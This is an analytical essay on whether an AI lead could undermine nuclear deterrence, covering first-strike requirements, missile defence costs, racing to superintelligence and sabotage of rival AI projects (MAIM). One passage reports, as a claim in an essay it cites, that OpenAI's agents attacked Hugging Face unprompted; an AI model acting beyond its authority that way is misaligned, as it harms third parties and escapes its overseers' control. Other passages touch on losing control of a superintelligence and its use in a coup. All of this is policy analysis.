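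Nuclear powers have tolerated serious attacks. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases in June 2025 and, by its own count, destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Most of the bases housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine arguably allowed a nuclear response to such an attack, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

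### Why impunity requires a strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance, which would let a leader get its way on many issues, from a strategic monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a leader with subnuclear dominance to win proxy wars, because nuclear threats are believable only when a state's vital interests are at stake. If the United States lost the AI race, they argue, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

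Economic strength does little to change this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

Inflicting a catastrophe on a nuclear power with impunity is much harder than winning proxy wars. An attack that killed millions, or cut off a country's electricity for months, would threaten the victim's survival, which is when the threat of nuclear retaliation is most credible. The leader would need a strategic monopoly to be confident of escaping retaliation.

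The threat of retaliation might not restrain the leader from using an untraceable pathogen, for as long as it stayed untraceable. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leader could also avoid retaliation by weakening a rival through many deniable attacks on its industry and research, each too small to justify nuclear war. But the essay concedes that nobody can predict which attack would provoke retaliation, since heads of state sometimes tolerate great harm and sometimes react violently to a minor provocation. An attack on ordinary communications could also spread to the networks that carry nuclear warnings and look like the start of a nuclear war.

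### Six things to get right at once

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what a disarming first strike requires. The attacker must:

1. keep the victim from launching its missiles on warning of the attack
2. find and destroy its submarines
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry missiles
4. destroy its missile silos
5. intercept whatever the victim still manages to launch
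6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that none of this is physically impossible and that cost has been the main obstacle. He thinks a large AI lead would make the second, fifth and sixth requirements much easier to meet. In his longer essay, he argues that the most feasible strike would come without warning in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.

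**Launch on warning.** A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a flattened path from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 minutes or less. In a 2006 study of a hypothetical American strike on Russia, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond. Such submarines already exist, so AI would help an attacker most by hacking warning and command systems. But the attacker could not test its malware on the real networks without risking discovery, and many of those networks are not connected to the internet.

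The attack would also have to do more than delay retaliation. Russia's Perimeter system can reportedly pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the country's leaders are dead, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister. A submarine crew can wait for hours, so a ten-minute delay would help the attacker only if it finds the submarine.

**Submarines.** AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake. Pimpale also lists satellite lasers that could see up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow a submarine after it was detected. But seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Shipping noise can mask that sound, and layers of water bend it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided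 because neither crew heard the other.

Geography helps some navies more than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean. Russia and China can keep theirs near home, where their own sensors and ships protect them.

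A leader that tracked most of the submarines could still face retaliation. If the attacks are independent, a 95 percent chance of success against each of ten submarines leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

**Mobile launchers** look more vulnerable, because AI is good at searching images and the United States already collects more satellite data than its analysts can study. Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France have none. Their owners can hide them in tunnels or under netting, build decoys, and drive them at night or under cloud. These measures don't require advanced AI, but they do require warning, and a launcher parked in its garrison is an easy target.

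The attacker knows where the missile silos are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. AI might improve guidance, but it can't by itself provide more warheads. Lieber and Press counted 799 targets in Russia and estimated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. According to the Pentagon, China had about 600 warheads in 2025. Aiming two at each of the 450 US silos, some of which are empty, would take 900. Better accuracy could lower these numbers, but China could not disarm the United States with its present arsenal, however good its AI.

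### The price of stopping a missile

The leader can tolerate a few surviving weapons if it can shoot down the missiles carrying them, which it can't do reliably today. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96 percent chance of stopping it, if the shots are independent, but 11 warheads would use up all the interceptors.

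Pimpale uses an example to show how AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the rival can add missiles more cheaply than the leader can stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs the rival $1 million, the leader gains the advantage.

The example assumes one interceptor per missile. In practice the leader may need several shots at each object, and it may be unable to tell warheads from decoys. The table adds illustrative figures for both:

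| Case | Retaliator spends | Leader spends |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, one $10 million interceptor | $1 million | $10 million |
| One missile, one $100,000 interceptor | $1 million | $100,000 |
| The same, with four shots at each object | $1 million | $400,000 |
| The same, with five decoys at $10,000 each | $1.05 million | $2.4 million |

Even at the lower price, a few good decoys return the advantage to the retaliator. The leader could avoid decoys by destroying missiles in their first minutes of flight, before they release any warheads or decoys. That requires interceptors in orbit, most of which are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million.

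Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If the number needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, they could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a nearly perfect first strike, but not an intact arsenal.

The example also assumes that only the leader's costs fall. A rival a few months behind in AI would soon have much the same engineering tools and could build cheaper missiles and decoys.

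### Could AI cut costs tenfold?

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, parts and factory labour.

If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require direct costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that direct costs also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

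That argument is good for small production runs, but a programme that built 100,000 interceptors would spread its design costs thinly, so metal, motors, propellant and launches would make up most of the cost. If each interceptor lasted five years in orbit, the leader would have to build and launch 20,000 replacements a year. Automated engineering would therefore probably save least on the system most important to Pimpale's argument. A tenfold cut in cost is still possible. Launching a kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about a twentieth of what it cost on the Space Shuttle, but that reduction took years of changes to how companies build, fly and reuse rockets, as well as better design.

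Pimpale's date of the mid-2030s is based on the assumption that AI will keep improving at about its recent pace until it can do most programming and routine office work. He cites tests in which AI systems of 2026 complete one-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. AI may be able to do the programming sooner than he expects, since METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. Its ability to engineer physical equipment is less certain, and Pimpale admits that AI is still poor at physical reasoning and that experiments would eventually limit the pace.

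He then allows two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. A lead of four to eight months would run out long before then. His forecast therefore holds only if the lead is much longer than any measured today, or if the rival fails to respond. A failure to respond seems unlikely, since China roughly tripled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025.

### A strike that kills fewer people

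Large warheads aimed at silos would spread fallout and kill millions of people. Pimpale expects that missiles accurate to within a few metres would need only much smaller warheads, which could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. Leaders who would refuse to kill millions might consider a strike on that smaller scale.

Fewer deaths might also make retaliation less likely. A president who had lost most of the country's nuclear weapons but none of its cities might negotiate, because firing the few that remained would invite the destruction of those cities. This is one of the better arguments that an imperfect strike could succeed. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on the president's restraint, after hitting the country with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

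Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could fully test a plan based on that claim in advance, and it would be hard to tell from a superintelligence's answers whether it was right.

### The case that deterrence survives

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, and again in the interview, that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker has to solve several hard problems at once while the defender needs only a few surviving weapons. They expect missile defence to remain especially difficult. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

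AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may improve military deception enough for deterrence to hold. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. An attacker that detected what seemed to be forty submarines when its rival owned twelve would not know which to follow.

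Nuclear strategists disagree about how many weapons must survive a first strike to deter an attacker. One school thinks destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. The other, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the second school is right, AI could make American nuclear threats more believable even if it fell far short of enabling a perfect first strike.

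Pimpale and Winter-Levy largely agree about what a first strike requires but differ mainly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. He and Lalwani accept that if AI went from below human level to far above it within months, this could change whether the threat of retaliation still restrains the leader, though Winter-Levy expects politics, testing and military bureaucracy to slow the leader down.

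The worrying case is an advance that rivals cannot see. A network of 100,000 interceptors would take years to launch, and rivals could watch it happen. But an AI that suddenly got better at analysing satellite images the leader already had could reveal where a rival's mobile launchers were without the leader building anything visible. The rival might leave them parked because it did not know that anything had changed.

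### What a lagging state can do

The simplest response is to make the arsenal harder to destroy. A state can keep more submarines at sea, disperse its launchers, build decoys and bury extra communication cables. It can also prepare delivery systems that missile defences would not stop. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. A state could also sabotage the leader's AI project or seek a treaty.

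Other measures would preserve the threat of retaliation but make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to consider giving more officers the authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. It is doubtful that explosions at a remote site would have this effect, because most models of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities, but a bomb designed to spread fallout might serve the same purpose.

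*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep adapting. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would give it time that it could not use well. The essay considers smaller nuclear powers the most exposed. These judgements are informal, but they suggest that a state's own AI industry could matter as much to its deterrent as the number of its warheads.

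### Fear before any capability exists

Leaders can act on the fear that a rival could disarm them before they have proof. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence agencies ran Operation RYaN, which looked for signs that the West was about to attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. The United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without great risk to itself, but Soviet fear of such an attack made the false alarm more dangerous.

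Pimpale expects that, before anyone builds the systems he describes, the same fear would lead governments to expand their arsenals, rely more on launching at the first warning and threaten one another's satellites. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that military AI could leave commanders less time to think, and that they may trust a machine's confident output over their own judgement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

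Some American projects already resemble parts of Pimpale's list. The United States is developing space-based interceptors under its Golden Dome programme and plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028. American officials can describe both as defensive, but Chinese planners could see them as preparations for a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about how they describe a race for advanced AI, because boasting about a future wonder weapon could set off a nuclear build-up even if the weapon never worked.

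## Staying ahead as a protection

A state can try to stop a rival from using an AI lead against it by staying ahead itself. This response is the closest to current US policy. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

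His claim is more modest than it sounds, because staying ahead can prevent a rival from dominating but does much less to prevent a rival, or a terrorist group with an open-weight model, from doing harm. A better model helps American defenders find flaws before attackers do, but this protects them only if someone then fixes the flaws. It also doesn't stop China from reaching the same capability a few months later, and a cyberweapon that the American model could have built in the spring is still dangerous when the Chinese model builds it in the autumn.

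### Spending the lead on safety

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in AI needs its head start for safety as much as for military strength. He expects developers to struggle to control AI that rapidly becomes much smarter than they are. They may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from improving AI to making it controllable. He thinks a developer two months ahead of China would not dare to do either, while one with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of that lead.

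He considers a treaty too fragile to do the same job. Arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so one that cheated by building a few more gained little. But a state that secretly restarted its AI project might gain a decisive advantage within months.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. The introduction to an interview with him, *Ben Buchanan on AI*, summarises his view that America's lead in computing power provides time but not safety, and that it will disappear unless the government builds up energy supply and enforcement, and learns to use AI well itself.

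In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues for using the lead to slow down now, because AI has sped up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly and with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace, and governments would seek coordination with China. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when he thought studying models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

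Yet Amodei believes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", partly because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard reports that he would therefore let democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. He wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and supports chip controls and action against unauthorised copying to preserve it.

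These aims are hard to reconcile. If Chinese developers keep their old pace, every month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. Measured leads run from about four to eight months, so Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than any of these leads, so it would require either a much larger lead or a Chinese slowdown. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat anyway, because those who learn from American models would have less to learn from.

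A leader could also devote computing power to safety instead of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's. At that ratio, the United States could use half of its computing power for safety research and still have five times China's total for everything else. But no single developer controls all of the American computing power, and many of the chips serve paying customers.

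Someone must also be willing to give up some of the lead to slow development. In September, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Bessent has said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). The administration has since backed steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is its term for AI in general). But outside inspection is a small concession compared with a delay, and the administration still rejects the part of Buchanan's plan that would use the lead to slow down, though it accepts the part about staying ahead.

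Companies have their own reasons to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A plan that slows everyone while holding back Chinese competitors would suit Anthropic. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast is safe, though it doesn't make the plan wrong. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also accelerates the whole field.

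### Ahead in what?

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows what leading means. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Bauschard would ask whether an advantage works outside tests, whether the other side has countermeasures and whether it will outlast the next model release. A Chinese system that could attack American weapons without American systems detecting or stopping it would meet this standard, unlike a higher benchmark ranking.

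Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the race to AGI but is much less secure in the others, which include adopting AI in the economy and national security agencies. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, also distinguishes leading at the frontier from adopting AI at home and spreading American AI abroad. He sees hardware as the main American advantage for the next several years (ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). A policy aimed only at having the best model could succeed and still leave the United States weaker than China.

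An essay in Lawfare doubts that anyone can win an AI race. It argues that a temporary lead brings little reward, because new weapons have always spread to other states able to build them and digital technology is easier to copy than most. A lasting victory would require using the lead to disable the competitor permanently. A leader that never uses its advantage against its rival has to stay ahead indefinitely, but planning to use it gives the rival good reason to act first.

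### How a race could defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman build on this problem in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that states, which care most about their own survival, know it. They derive three dangers from this.

**War.** If an American superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project succeeded. It could attack data centres and chip factories with malware or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and reject them all:

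- China might not realise what is coming, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety.

Good security would keep China from erasing the American lead by stealing the research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

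A supporter of racing could reject the first of these replies, since a lead takes years to build and an unaware rival may become aware later. The supporter could also deny that China would attack a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think that a government facing permanent subjection might take that risk, and they cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly went to war. The war game is weak evidence, though, because its players risked nothing. Aschenbrenner doesn't dispute this step. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and hopes that a large enough lead will keep the United States safe despite them.

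Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risk of losing control of an AI, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse. An AI able to defeat every army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to be decisive against rivals only months behind, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Supporters of racing reply that a comfortable lead allows the developer to slow down, and that safety researchers need highly capable models to study. This is a good answer if the lead is two years, but Aschenbrenner, who supports racing, doesn't expect the developer to slow down if the lead is only two months.

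A superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government agency, the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could stage a coup, and a race would have given them a reason to work in secret. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to restrain them, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that checks and balances could. A supporter of staying ahead could still argue that a Chinese victory would be worse, because loyal robot soldiers and police could make a dictatorship permanent. That gives a democracy a reason to prefer its own victory, but it doesn't show that the country would remain a democracy after winning.

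In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add slower dangers, such as repeated disruptions that wear a society down until it collapses, or competition that pushes people to hand one decision after another to AI. These dangers have different causes, so refuting one does little to refute the others. The two philosophers also think that winning would bring less than supporters of racing expect. To answer their doubts about theft and military dominance, supporters have to show that an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for spying or slow adoption to cancel the winner's advantage.

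This last objection partly undercuts the argument about war, because China has much less reason to attack to stop superintelligence if it would not be decisive. But China would act on its beliefs, even if they were wrong. The worst case is a race that both governments wrongly believe to be decisive, because it carries the full risk of war while the winner gains much less than either expects.

### Two versions of the same choice

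Both papers use game theory to ask whether states could avoid a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think that the states face a trust dilemma. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
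| Trust dilemma | 10 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it should race only if it expects the rival to race. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so the state should hold back if *p* is greater than one in nine, or about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set at 10. If it were only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

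Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will race, accepting a 10 percent risk of human extinction. But the example leaves out war. If racing also brought an independent 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. A reliable way to check on China would also favour restraint, because it would reduce the 20 percent risk.

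The case for staying ahead therefore rests heavily on the belief that China will race whatever the United States does. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, and warned that China would be more likely to race if the United States did.

### An American lead seen from China

Chinese officials describe American AI much as Bessent describes China's. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. KPBS also reports that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest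 Test* quotes the newspaper's claim that the essay was trying to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told reporters that talks on sensitive technology first require political trust, and that China would like the United States to lift export controls and other "containment measures" (NDTV). Victor Gao, vice-president of the think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (NDTV Profit).

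These are public statements by people with an interest in portraying American controls as aggression, and some were made in response to accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. None threatens an attack on a data centre. Gao pointed instead to China's control of rare earths, metals used in guided missiles and drones. Beijing has already used that control to make Trump retreat from very high tariffs, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If the United States tries to widen its lead, it could therefore lose some of the supplies it needs to stay ahead.

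Nuclear weapons are a more serious matter. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists think stability depends on mutual vulnerability, which a decisive American lead would end. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. That is a forecast by outsiders, but it follows from the assumptions Americans use to justify racing.

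### When a lead protects and when it provokes

A lead of a few months protects the leading country if it uses the time to repair its networks and prepare for epidemics. Rivals may resent such a lead, but they can tolerate it because their nuclear weapons still work. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't apply to this kind of lead, and they say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

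A lead becomes provocative when a rival believes it will soon be decisive and can still be stopped. The danger is therefore greatest while the lead is growing. For this period, Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

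China might not trust the promise, because the United States would be gaining the power to break it. China would still have its missiles, since disarming it would take years even on Pimpale's forecast. Its leaders might take the deal, or they might decide that they would never be in a better position to fight. They would have more reason to trust a promise that left their deterrent intact, but to make that promise, the United States would have to give up the strategic monopoly that made winning seem so valuable.

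Amodei's latest proposal, in his November essay, moves some way in that direction. He calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Such limits would make an American lead less frightening to China if it could check that American companies obeyed them. If it couldn't, the United States would slow down without reassuring China, and a Chinese project with no such limit might overtake it.

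The United States would face the same decision if China pulled ahead. Bessent has said there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins" (The Straits Times), and a government that believed this would have little reason to wait for proof that China meant harm.

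## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that can't match the leader in AI could threaten to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this even if no one recommends it. A superintelligence would threaten the lagging state's survival whether or not the leader kept control of it, so the lagging state has reason to disable the project before the leader finishes it. A leader that understands this expects to lose its investment and doesn't bid for dominance, and the lagging state holds back for the same reason. This standoff is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

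Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that sabotage, or fear of it, will stop the United States from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. The recommendation is that governments should help bring this about, so that the United States and China advance slowly together. Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation could be wrong, because two states certain to attack each other's projects might still be wise to protect their own.

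The idea of using force to limit AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He wanted a treaty first, with force used only to uphold it, whereas MAIM starts with the threat of force, which its supporters hope will push states towards a treaty.

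### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. espionage, to learn how far the project has got
2. covert sabotage, which slows the project while its developers may not realise that anyone is interfering
3. open cyberattacks on the project or the services it depends on
4. physical strikes on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

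They expect a state to start near the bottom of the escalation ladder and think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Starting low gives the other government a chance to back down. MIRI adds that it also lets the attacker learn how much the milder attacks achieve, which nobody knows in advance. Delaney extends the ladder to nuclear weapons. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a foreign state could stir up existing local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need, which would be milder than any cyberattack.

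To keep such attacks from turning into a war, governments would tell one another in advance what each step of escalation means. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would not harden those sites, because a state that buried its data centre would seem to be preparing a project nobody could stop. They would also separate dangerous projects, especially fully automated AI research, from the data centres that run ordinary services. Inspections could help a rival tell the two apart.

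Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should favor less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and sabotage it with a cyberattack when they might otherwise use a missile. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can get into may also be open to thieves who would sell the model to anyone, including the terrorists Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep from obtaining weights. A developer would need security good enough to stop criminals but not a great power, and this will become harder to achieve as AI makes criminals better at hacking.

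### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name copies mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | Cities and their people | An AI project and, at the top of the ladder, other assets |
| When the threatening state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its AI |
| What prompts it to act | Incoming missiles | A judgement about the rival's research |
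| Whether the victim can recover | Perhaps never | Possibly within months |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think AI lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, a clear view of the danger, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still hit back after a first strike, whether its attack would succeed, and whether anyone can keep control of the weapon.

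Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. They argue that a saboteur acts first, so it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. They also argue that the fear of sabotage can restrain whoever leads in AI, even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

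That reply deals with two of the seven features, but it makes the success of the attack more important. Iran is also an awkward example because it had no nuclear weapons. The United States could attack Iranian sites without risking its own cities, whereas a Chinese strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Until the American AI project neutralises China's deterrent, both countries' nuclear weapons still work, and the American ones help protect the project from sabotage.

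*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts another difference into a formula. Suppose that a nuclear first strike would win a prize worth *V*, disarms the enemy with probability *π*, costs *I* to carry out, and leads to a disaster costing *D* if it fails. Striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and a 10 percent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. A worse disaster raises that threshold, so fear of nuclear war restrains both sides. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, *D* doesn't affect whether a state races, because waiting does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that its rival may cause anyway. MAIM is an attempt to restore a penalty for racing, but on the lower steps of the ladder the penalty is only the loss of the project.

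### How reliable sabotage would have to be

Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. The strength of this objection depends on how likely sabotage is to work and on what the state gets for holding back.

For illustration, let victory be worth 100 to the leader and let the project cost 5. If giving up is worth nothing, the leader will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of stopping it. Other assumptions lower the figure:

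| What the leader faces | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
|---|---|
| Loss of the project only | 95% |
| Loss of the project and a punishment worth 50 | 63% |
| Loss of the project, or a settlement worth 30 if it holds back | 65% |
| The punishment and the offer of a settlement | 43% |

MIRI expects sabotage to be too unreliable to deter a leader that thinks world domination is at stake. States would then have to threaten punishment as well, perhaps attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Sabotage would then need a lower chance of success to deter the leader, but states would lose the main advantage of deterrence by denial, which is that it is usually less likely to lead to a wider war. MIRI also allows that cautious leaders might be deterred by a lower chance of successful sabotage than calculated, because they could dread losing a huge investment.

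The settlement is the better answer to Rehman, because halting is not the same as losing the project if the rival halts too. But this requires the threatening state to restrain itself. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would gain nothing by stopping. Delaney thinks a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own.

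A leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to limit itself in this way.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not protect its data centres in time. No one can reliably defend a large above-ground site against the newest missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack during construction. Even a finished bunker would be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI laboratories have lax security, that protecting them would divert effort from the race, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

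The critics doubt that an attack would reach enough of the project. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined developer to spread its training across several sites, hide some of them, move work away from damaged ones and rebuild what it lost. MIRI points out that developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware also varies between sites and belongs to different companies, so operators might contain an attack before it spread far.

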